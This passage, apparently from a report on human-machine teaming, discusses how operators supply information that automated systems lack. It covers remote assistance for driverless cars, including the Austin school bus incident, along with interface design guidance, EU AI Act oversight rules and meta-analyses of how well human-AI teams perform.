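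An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" avoids that problem, but the operator must again guess what the software lacks. Tang and colleagues ban such questions because an operator with a written list of hidden facts could read it out. A real dispatcher has no such list but might still mention the driver's deadline, so the ban may make the task harder than it would be at work.

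Agents also tend to ask several things at once. Pu and colleagues had a language model check the wording of agents' questions, and it found faults in 45% to 97% of the runs that included questions, depending on the agent. The most common fault was a compound question, which an operator may answer only in part.

The flooded path example shows why "I cannot tell" should be among the answers. Suppose the person is 90% accurate when she can see the path, but half the time she can't see it and has to guess. She is then right 70% of the time, and her answers are worth nothing. If she can say "I cannot tell" instead, her other answers are 90% accurate and asking her is worth 2.6. That response also lets the robot stop waiting, whereas after silence a reply might still come.

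The operator also needs to see what the question is about. A remote worker can tell a driverless car whether a school bus is letting children off only if the car sends a clear picture. It may be better to show the picture without the software's guess, because an early proposal changed how pilots assessed the weather in the flight-planning experiments. That inference comes from a different task and would need to be tested.

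### The cost of interrupting

The burden a question places on the user is the least certain number in the calculation. Dong and colleagues set it by hand, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave it to the user. Pu and colleagues varied it only by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. In 300 runs, the model asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Its average score rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. Agents can evidently take a stated burden into account, but the experiment did not interrupt any real users.

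Research with people shows that when a question is asked matters, as well as how many are asked. Gulati and colleagues cite Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), who found that an interruption's effect on a task depends on its timing, and Mark and colleagues (2008), who measured the burden of recovering from one. An agent could hold a minor question until the operator finishes her current task, but it should not wait long to ask about the goal.

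Slow replies also reduce the value of asking. If the delivery robot loses 1 point for each minute of delay, asking is no longer worthwhile when a 90% accurate answer takes more than about five minutes. The software therefore needs a time limit and a safe action to take when the limit passes. Rosenthal and colleagues have the robot choose the best action that does not involve asking. For their indoor search system, Burks and colleagues suggest displaying several of the most valuable questions together, which would let the operator start with one she can answer.

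## Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are probably the largest public test of whether people can supply information an automated system lacks. When the driving software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to someone in an office thousands of miles away and use the answer to decide what to do. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week with this help available.

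Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. He was replying to Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven companies the same month to ask how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the companies' practices based on their replies.

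### How a Waymo car gets an answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that when a car comes to roadworks with an unusual pattern of cones, its software can send a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

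The operator then answers the car's question. She can also mark a lane as closed or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, she can propose a path. For example, she might suggest that the car make way for a lorry in a blocked street by using a private driveway, which the cars normally avoid.

The software keeps using the car's sensors while it waits for a remote agent to reply. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. When an answer arrives, the software may use it, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of the company's videos, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. If the problem persists, the car may stay where it is until a roadside crew collects it.

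A reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Because she does not watch particular vehicles, she has little chance to offer facts the software has not requested. Operators in the questions-only version of the drone search had the same problem.

Waymo's software also sends requests when it could confidently proceed without help, which the company describes as an extra safeguard. These requests cause little disruption if the car does not have to wait for an answer. But if the software's plan was already right, an answer can only confirm it or make it worse, so the safeguard works only if the software does not automatically accept an unexpected answer.

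### Staff, delay and licences

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. Waymo measures agents' correctness and handling time, and an agent who makes a mistake has to retrain before returning to live work.

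The companies differ in what they let remote staff do and in how quickly information travels. The table draws on their letters and on figures they later gave Markey's office. The delays are one-way, and are averages or medians unless marked otherwise.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
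| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the vehicle's own proposal | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent; 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it | Texas, California | Not given |
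| Waymo | Answer questions, mark lanes as closed or propose a path | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US centres; 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no research that sets a limit for remote assistance. A car doing 35 mph travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. That matters a great deal to someone steering the car, but hardly at all to an agent supplying information to a stationary one. The extra tenth of a second of delay for agents in the Philippines is also small compared with the seconds an agent needs to look at the picture and reply.

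Those seconds are the more serious delay because a school bus can switch on its lights after the agent has looked but before her answer arrives. The software therefore has to check whether the answer still fits the scene. Waymo says its software keeps checking suggestions this way.

Markey's office also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local driving licences rather than US ones. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules of the places they serve. How much a licence matters probably depends on the task. An agent can report that a red light is flashing without knowing traffic law, but may need that knowledge to propose a path around a stopped bus.

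Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff drive vehicles remotely as part of the service. Its letter says staff may take control only at 2 mph or less, after every other option has failed, and may then drive at up to 10 mph. Taking control this way is an override. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises the news site Electrek's analysis of Tesla's crash reports. In each case, a remote operator had taken over. One car hit a metal fence at 8 mph and another hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. A third hit a skip and a fourth hit a parked car, both at about 1 mph or less. The fifth hit a tree stump.

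At 9 mph, a car covers a metre in a quarter of a second, so delay could have contributed to the faster crashes, but the summary does not show that it did. Remote drivers also tend to take over cars that are already stuck in awkward places. Tesla does not publish the number of takeovers, so five crashes could be a high or low rate.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented failure of remote assistance involved a simple question and a one-word answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

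At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus. There was no crash.

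The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its account does not cover what the agent could see, why she answered as she did, how confident the software was before it sent the question, or whether the car would have moved off without her answer. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, and "No" does not show which of them the agent was rejecting.

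Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture and whether she held a US licence. Neither seems a likely explanation. She was in Michigan, the typical delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus seems to have had its signals on when the car stopped. Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence. But these inferences rest on general figures, and the connection that morning may have been unusually bad.

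The incident was one of a series. By late January, Waymo cars had received at least two dozen violations for passing school buses in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but the company refused. Talk1370, a local radio station, reports that the NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation. CBS expected the inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

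Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software and correct their behaviour around school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicles, opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

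None of these accounts gives the number of incidents in which an agent had answered a question. The wrong answer on 12 January is therefore not enough to explain the series, and some of the cars may have passed buses without any human advice.

### How much one "No" should count

Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer, so these figures are assumptions. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time whether the signals are on or off.

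In 1,000 such scenes, the signals would be on in 900, and agents would wrongly say "No" in 45 of them. The signals would be off in the other 100, and agents would rightly say "No" in 95. The software would therefore receive 140 "No" answers, 45 of them when the signals were on. Even though agents are right 95% of the time, a "No" still leaves a 32% chance that children are boarding. This calculation uses the same rule that combined the drone's readings with its operator's reports.

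The result depends heavily on the software's estimate before it asks.

| Estimated chance of active signals before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 84% | 22% |

Whether the car should then move depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly passing the bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance of active signals is below about 1%. If that chance starts at 90%, even two independent "No" answers would not lower it enough. If it starts at 10%, a single "No" would bring it down to 0.6% and the car could proceed.

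A second opinion adds less than the table suggests if both agents look at the same picture, because glare that hides a stop arm from one also hides it from the other. If the second agent is wrong half the time when the first is wrong, two "No" answers leave about a 20% chance that both are wrong, compared with 2.4% if their errors were independent. The second agent would add more if she had a different camera view or later video and did not know the first agent's answer.

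If the first agent unexpectedly answers "No", the software could also mark the flashing lights it detected and ask her to look again. She might notice something she missed or explain that the lights belong to a tow truck. The software should get her first answer before showing her what it detected.

A cautious default would act on a "Yes" immediately and keep the car where it is. After a "No", it would release the car only if the car's cameras also showed the stop arms folded or the bus moving away. A mistaken "Yes" would usually cause a short wait.

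However, standing still is not always safe. Mondaq (2026) describes a letter of 8 July in which NHTSA warned developers about a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. A car in an ambulance's way cannot wait for three people to agree, so the amount of confirmation required has to depend on the scene. This makes the confirmation process harder to program and test.

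The arithmetic does not show that Waymo's software gave the agent's answer too much weight. If the software's initial estimate of the chance of active signals had been only 50%, a "No" would have reduced it to 5%. Its designers may also have believed that agents were right far more than 95% of the time. But an agent's record on all requests could be a poor guide to her accuracy on requests like this one, because the software tends to send requests about scenes that are hard to interpret.

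### Advice, driving and the safety of the combination

All seven companies told Markey that their software stays in control and would not follow dangerous advice. His office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The companies' assurance is more convincing for collisions than for misread signals. Software can check a proposed path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But when it requests a fact because it cannot interpret the scene, it has much less to check the operator's answer against.

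Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks that the companies' distinction between advising and driving hides the agents' role. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task, and says that this happened before one reported Waymo mishap. Waymo calls an agent's answer one additional input, but Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also an input.

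A remote assistant's answer differs from a press on a pedal because Waymo's software can reject it. But if the software follows nearly every answer, this ability makes little practical difference. Waymo has not published the share of answers its software rejects, a figure that would help settle the argument.

Koopman's main question is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. Crash data provide evidence that they are. Waymo's letter reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo's cars had remote agents available, so these results cover the cars and agents together, including the agents' mistakes.

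Crash figures leave out the Austin incident because there was no collision. Waymo told CBS it was confident that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but its statement gave no comparable rate. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman puts the rate of school-bus violations by Waymo's cars at perhaps ten times that of human drivers, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

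### What the companies have not disclosed

Markey asked how often the vehicles use remote assistance and how often it changes their plans. All seven companies declined to say. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate how often agents are wrong, so the error in Austin could be one in a hundred similar answers or one in a million. They also cannot tell whether a fleet is becoming less dependent on people, or whether one company's cars need more help than another's.

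Waymo's staffing figures do not show how often its cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents working without a pause could handle about 1.4 million requests a week, or 3.5 per ride. If requests filled only 5% of their time, they would handle about one for every six rides. Both rates are compatible with what the company has published.

The companies say that the figures are trade secrets, and some add that publishing them would mislead people. May Mobility points out that the industry has no standard way of counting. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because most requests end before an agent replies. That is a fair objection to publishing a single total, which would mix checks for litter on the back seat with questions about school buses, but it is a weaker reason not to publish how many answers of each type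 changed a car's plan and what share of them proved wrong.

Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests its software has become better at driving around such obstacles. Total requests for help may not have fallen, however, because other kinds of request may have increased.

### Rules on remote assistance

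The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings in spring 2026. Companies could follow a voluntary best practice that an industry consortium issued in 2023. In 2025, a few months before the incident on East Oltorf Street, the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo and confirmed that its policies and practices conformed to that best practice. Some state rules also apply. Zoox, for example, trains its staff to meet requirements set by California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

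Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA on 31 March to investigate the companies' remote operations. His office also announced a forthcoming bill on where assistants may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report.

NHTSA has begun with non-binding guidance. On 30 July, its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced the first update since 2017 to its technical guidance on automated vehicles, with remote assistance among the main topics. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will release draft chapters one at a time, take comments for at least a year and then combine the chapters. A final version is therefore unlikely before the summer of 2027.

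Binding rules will take longer. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency started work in March on performance requirements for automated driving, which would have to be based on objective tests. It is also funding a three-year industry project to gather data for them. In June, the United States voted for a United Nations regulation that covers driverless vehicles in general, including how manufacturers make the case for their safety and monitor them on the road.

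In July, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, although the vehicles do not meet every federal standard. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox's remote operators must all be in the United States and that the company must report inappropriate stops as well as crashes.

A rule about where remote agents work would not have prevented the error in Austin, since the agent was in Michigan. Streetsblog USA proposes limits on the assistance itself and says regulators should know which actions a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw the helper's authority. An objective test could go further by deliberately giving the car a wrong answer. The tester would park a school bus with its stop arms out, answer "No" to the car's question and see whether the car stayed where it was.

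## What design guidance requires of the interface

Rules for driverless cars are still being drafted, but designers of other systems can already use general guidance on how people and machines should work together. Most of that guidance concerns what people need to see and control, rather than how a system should take in what they know.

### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from how a person and a robot depend on each other. A dependency is "hard" if one of them cannot do the task without the other. It is "soft" if help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain.

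An interface needs observability, predictability and directability to support these dependencies. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software assigns patients to beds, and a manager knows that Ward 6 will close on Thursday for repairs.

- Observability means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. The manager can see that the software still counts Ward 6's 20 beds as available on Thursday.
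- Predictability means that each partner can rely on the other's actions when planning its own. The manager knows that once she enters the closure, the software will stop booking patients into Ward 6 and look for other beds for those already booked.
- Directability means that each partner can influence what the other does. The manager enters the closure, and the schedule changes.

Johnson and colleagues' account of directability covers orders, suggestions, warnings and other information likely to change the partner's behaviour, so the manager directs the software even though she doesn't choose anyone's bed. The three properties also apply to the manager. For example, the software might prompt her to say whether the ward's day clinic will close too.

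To work out the detailed requirements, designers break the task into parts, list the knowledge and abilities each part needs, and rate how well the person and the software could each do that part or help with it. The scheduling software can find free beds faster than the manager, but it cannot detect a leaking ceiling. If the designers decide that she should supply such facts, she needs to see which beds the software is counting, and her entry has to change the schedule. If the software is supposed to check with her before moving patients, it has to do so every time.

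The main evidence for the method is the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Johnson and colleagues' team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose it could not recognise. The operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene and dragged it back into line with the sensor data when it drifted. This happened 34 times in five runs.

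The team first tried to automate the grasp with a fixed script, which kept failing because the operator could not check or correct it. They then let the operator see each action in advance and change, repeat or skip it. In the competition, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight.

However, the team had also put a lot of work into making the robot walk reliably, which may explain much of its lead, and a competition does not control for such differences.

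### Requirements from MITRE and the National Academies

McDermott and colleagues compiled MITRE's guide from a review of research on human-machine teaming, and they cite the source publication for most of its requirements. The requirements are deliberately general, so developers are supposed to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role and adapt the list to their own system.

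The guide requires that people be able to enter information the algorithms did not initially consider. For this requirement, it cites only a 2016 book chapter by Emilie Roth and colleagues on collaborative planning systems. A related requirement is to tell the user what the system left out. In the guide's example, a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and notifies the pilot that it did not consider the wind.

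The table applies some of the guide's other requirements to the hospital.

| Theme | What the system must do | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Accept detailed constraints and let people change default assumptions | Ward 6 takes no new patients from Wednesday but keeps its current ones until Thursday |
| Common ground | Share a picture of the problem and recognise when to ask for help | The manager and the software work from the same map of open and closed wards |
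| Operator privilege | Let the operator override it, stop it or exceed its normal limits when she thinks it necessary | The manager keeps one bed open for a patient who is too ill to move |
| Information sources | Show where information came from, how certain it is and when it last changed | The map shows that the maintenance department reported the closure at 9:10 |

McDermott and colleagues warn that the requirements may contradict each other because they are not all meant for one system. For example, the rule about exceeding normal limits comes from a 1997 work by Charles Billings on aviation automation. Another requirement, based on a 2004 paper about trust, is that designers should consider giving the automation final authority over some time-critical decisions.

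An 11-member expert committee sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming*. The committee reviewed the research and heard from workshop speakers, and outside experts reviewed its draft. The report mainly proposes research topics, so it is less specific about interfaces than MITRE's guide.

The committee believed that people should generally have authority over the AI system, for ethical and practical reasons. It judged that a human-AI team will outperform either one alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its output, and control it in time. This list does not include giving the system information, although "control" could cover it.

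These sources agree on a good deal, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. Roth sat on the National Academies committee, and Cindy Dominguez, who co-wrote MITRE's guide, reviewed the committee's draft. Both the guide and coactive design draw on the *Ten Challenges* paper by Klein and colleagues, which Bradshaw co-wrote.

### The legal duty to allow an override

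Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely.

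These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI connected with products under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

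Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system's output, but it does not require a way to give the system new information. If it covered the hospital's software, the provider could probably meet the override requirement by letting the manager reverse any bed assignment and switch the software off. Without a way to tell the software that Ward 6 is closing, she might have to reverse 20 assignments there one at a time while it kept sending new patients. Article 14 also requires that people can "intervene in the operation" of the system. A provider could meet this requirement with a field for new information, but a stop button might also be enough.

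Of these texts, only MITRE's guide explicitly requires a system to accept information that its algorithms lacked, and the guide is not binding.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. At the hospital, for example, a manager may know that the software can be wrong but have no time to reverse 20 assignments.

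The Act affects aviation indirectly, because the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under the EU's civil aviation law. In July 2026, the EU extended this obligation to more parts of the aviation law but kept the sector's own authorities and approval procedures. Article 14 can therefore lead to aviation rules that require systems to allow overrides, but a duty to accept information from pilots or controllers would have to come from another source.

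### Requirements by stage

The guidance and the experiments suggest requirements for each stage of an entry, from noticing that information is missing to checking later whether the entry helped. Some of these requirements have stronger evidence than others.

| Stage | What the hospital's software could show or do | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show which inputs are used and missing | "Uses bookings and bed counts. Does not use building works." | Experiments, with mixed results |
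| Accept information in the form people hold it | Accept "Ward 6 closes on Thursday" | Experiments on related tasks |
| Record source and confidence | "Reported by maintenance. Reopening date provisional." | Expert opinion and simulations |
| Confirm the interpretation | "No new patients from 8:00 on Thursday. Is this right?" | Expert opinion; one incident suggests a need |
| Preview the effect | "12 bookings will move. 2 patients have no bed." | Expert opinion and use in a competition |
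| Let entries expire or be withdrawn | "Ends on Sunday. Renew or cancel?" | Expert opinion |
| Log entries | Save the entry, its author, the time and the old schedule | Expert opinion and user interviews |

On showing the inputs, feature transparency reduced errors in demand forecasting, but naming the missing inputs did not significantly improve predictions of house prices.

The form of an entry matters because a hospital manager, for example, may know that a ward is closing but not how many bed-hours the hospital will lose. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) advises designers to consider how well the input a system accepts matches what people can express, and how hard it is for the person and the system to obtain new information. This advice draws on workshop discussions and a reading of recent research, and experiments support parts of it. Forecasters gave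 an algorithm more useful input when they estimated only the effect of their private information, and typed sentences helped a simulated robot find objects sooner.

MITRE's requirements on sources concern information that the system shows to people, but it makes sense to apply them to what people enter as well, since other staff will rely on it. Confidence is harder to record. Weighting reports by their probability of being right helped the simulated Mars rover, but the online workers who labelled birds tended to give probabilities that were too extreme. The manager could instead mark a closure as "confirmed" or "provisional", and the software could track how often closures with each label go ahead. If 7 of the last 10 provisional closures went ahead, it could plan for a 70% chance that the next one will.

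The remote agent's mistaken "No" in Austin prompted the confirmation stage. If the software had replied "You are saying that the bus's signals are off", she might have noticed the error. Schrills and Franke point to conversational software that displays the details it has recognised, such as a location, so users can correct them.

In the robotics competition, a virtual arm showed each position before the robot moved, in green if the robot could reach it and in red if not. The operator used this preview for 99% of arm commands in the hose task. The other 1% required controlling the joints directly, and without that option the team would have failed three of its five runs. The preview was clearly useful, but these figures do not show how many mistakes it prevented. Schrills and Franke suggest offering an instant undo as well, which would help with effects that a preview misses.

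There is little guidance on when entries should expire. McDermott and colleagues require systems to show when information last changed and to let people update the problem as details emerge, but they do not mention an expiry date. Automatic expiry could also be dangerous, because if the repairs overran, the software might start sending patients to a ward still under repair. For a closure, it would be safer to remind the manager on Sunday and keep the ward closed until she replies.

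The case for logs comes partly from people who use planning software. In interview material that MITRE's guide uses as an example, military planners wanted a history of who changed a piece of information, when they changed it and when others received the change. Turchi and colleagues add that tracking who contributed what to a joint decision is hard, but essential if someone has to justify the decision later. The hospital should also save the schedule the software would have produced without the entry, as a retailer should when testing its planners' adjustments.

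### More display and more work

Following all of MITRE's requirements together would crowd the screen. The system should show its goals, progress, assumptions, sources, uncertainty and intermediate results, while using few windows and letting people spot problems at a glance. Johnson and colleagues caution that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and advise designers to provide only what the chosen forms of cooperation require.

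One solution is to put the details a click away. In another example from the guide, a planning system lets operators open a calculation to see how much weight each factor had. The hospital's main screen could mark Ward 6 as closed, and a second screen could show who reported it. Delaying some information can also help. The guide describes an assistant that immediately reports a missed step in a life-critical process but holds back new sensor information for two minutes, until the process is finished.

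A detailed display can still leave out information users need. In 2017, MITRE helped evaluate a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. The prototype showed what the software was working on, down to messages such as "retrieving routes", but did not explain why the software could not satisfy the preferences users had set.

### Free wording and checkable entries

McDermott and colleagues want people to be able to enter a rich set of constraints through a simple mechanism. Free text is simple and allows almost anything, but software cannot easily check it. "Ward 6 is closing on Thursday" could mean that the ward will stop admitting patients or that every patient has to leave. A form with a ward, a start time and a type of closure removes this ambiguity, but it has no place for "the lift will be out of order too, so don't send anyone in a wheelchair to Ward 7".

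The software could fill in the form from the manager's sentence and ask her to confirm the entries, as with a radiologist's typed note. This adds a step, and part of her message may still not fit any field. The interface should then keep the remaining text as a note for other staff and tell her that the schedule does not account for it. If it only displayed the whole message beside the new schedule, she might assume that the software had dealt with the lift.

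### Easy entry and protection from bad entries

An interface that makes it easy to report a closure also makes it easy to report one incorrectly. McDermott and colleagues require a system to keep itself safe when it receives incorrect information, but also not to hinder an operator who decides to exceed the system's normal limits. These requirements conflict when the operator is mistaken.

The amount of checking could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, for illustration, that one closure report in 50 names the wrong ward or day, and that sorting out the consequences takes ten hours of staff time. A confirmation step that takes one minute and catches 80% of these mistakes would save an average of

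1/50 × 0.8 × 600 minutes = 9.6 minutes per report

This is well worth a minute. If the entry is a note that a bed needs cleaning, and a mistake wastes only ten minutes, the same step would take a minute to save less than ten seconds.

Confirmation does not stop someone who enters false information on purpose, because that person will confirm it. MITRE's requirement covers "incorrect information" without separating lies from mistakes. A hospital could limit who can close a ward, compare the report with other records, or require a second person to approve it. A log would help identify the culprit, but only afterwards.

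Article 14 provides a legal precedent for requiring a second person. An organisation that uses remote biometric identification must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers this check disproportionate.

The response to a burst pipe cannot wait for a second manager's approval. The software could stop new bookings for Ward 6 as soon as the first report arrives, since bookings are fairly easy to restore, but require a second person's approval before it moves patients who are already there. In an emergency, staff would still need to be able to move patients whether or not the software has authorized it.

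## How well human-machine teams perform

Once the hospital manager can tell the software that Ward 6 is closing, the hospital can test whether the manager plans better with the software than alone. A stricter test compares the team with whichever of the two plans better alone. A team that does better than either one alone shows complementarity, which some papers call synergy.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 25 decisions. The person alone gets 15 wrong and the machine alone gets 13 wrong. If the team got 14 wrong, the machine would have helped the person, but the organisation would do better using the machine alone.

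In the example, the team makes nine mistakes. It could do much better, because the person and the machine are both wrong on only five of the decisions when working alone. The team adopts the person's answer in three of the eight cases where only she is right. It also gets three decisions right that both got wrong alone, and gets two wrong that the machine had right.

The right comparison for a human-machine team depends on the available alternatives. If a hospital cannot legally let software diagnose patients unsupervised, it mainly needs to know whether doctors do better with the software than without it. A retailer that could let its software order bread unsupervised also needs to know whether staff and software together do better than the software alone.

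### Experiments published up to mid-2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap in average performance divided by the typical spread of participants' scores.

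On average, human-machine teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or machine alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, teams would score about six points above people alone and two points below the better of the two. Only the comparison with people alone showed signs of publication bias, so 0.64 may be too high.

| Results included | Number of results | Team compared with the better party |
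|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| Decisions, such as classifying an image | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as writing a summary | 34 | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | 121 | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | 249 | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was significant. The difference between cases where the person was better alone and cases where the AI was better alone is clearer. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the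 time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

Two-thirds of the results come from tasks that the AI did better than people, so the overall average of −0.23 partly reflects which tasks researchers chose. Results also varied far more than chance would explain. An organisation would learn more from measuring how well its own staff and software perform separately than from this average.

Vaccaro and colleagues recorded each experiment's type of task, data, AI and participant, among other things, but not whether people were given information that the machine lacked. Their coding therefore cannot show how many experiments did this, which is the important question for this subject. In the typical decision task, the person and the AI each made a complete decision and then the person made the final choice. Someone who looks at the same bird photograph as the AI may see it differently, but has no additional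 information to supply.

The meta-analysis also left out tasks that the human or the machine could not do alone. The drone search in HARPS would not have qualified, because nobody tested the operators without the drone. The average is therefore weak evidence for or against teams in which the operator supplies missing facts.

One of the included experiments comes close. Physical therapists reviewed an AI system's analysis of a patient and gave the system feedback on particular features, which it then used to produce a new assessment. The new assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback. This was one of only three experiments that divided the work between person and machine in advance. In another, an AI that passed some images to people was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the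 AI alone. In the third, people who edited the AI's summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own. With only three experiments, the average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

### Practice and feedback

People can learn when to rely on a machine only if they find out whether they or the machine was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

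Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, teams with feedback had an average effect of 0.12 and teams without it had −0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its output, with effects of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This might be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original analysis, which averaged the two conditions together. People who later see the right answer can discover that a convincing explanation was wrong.

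None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The figure of 0.30 also comes from only 24 results. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative, but it is consistent with the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues. In that experiment, people who saw the true prices worked out which missing features mattered.

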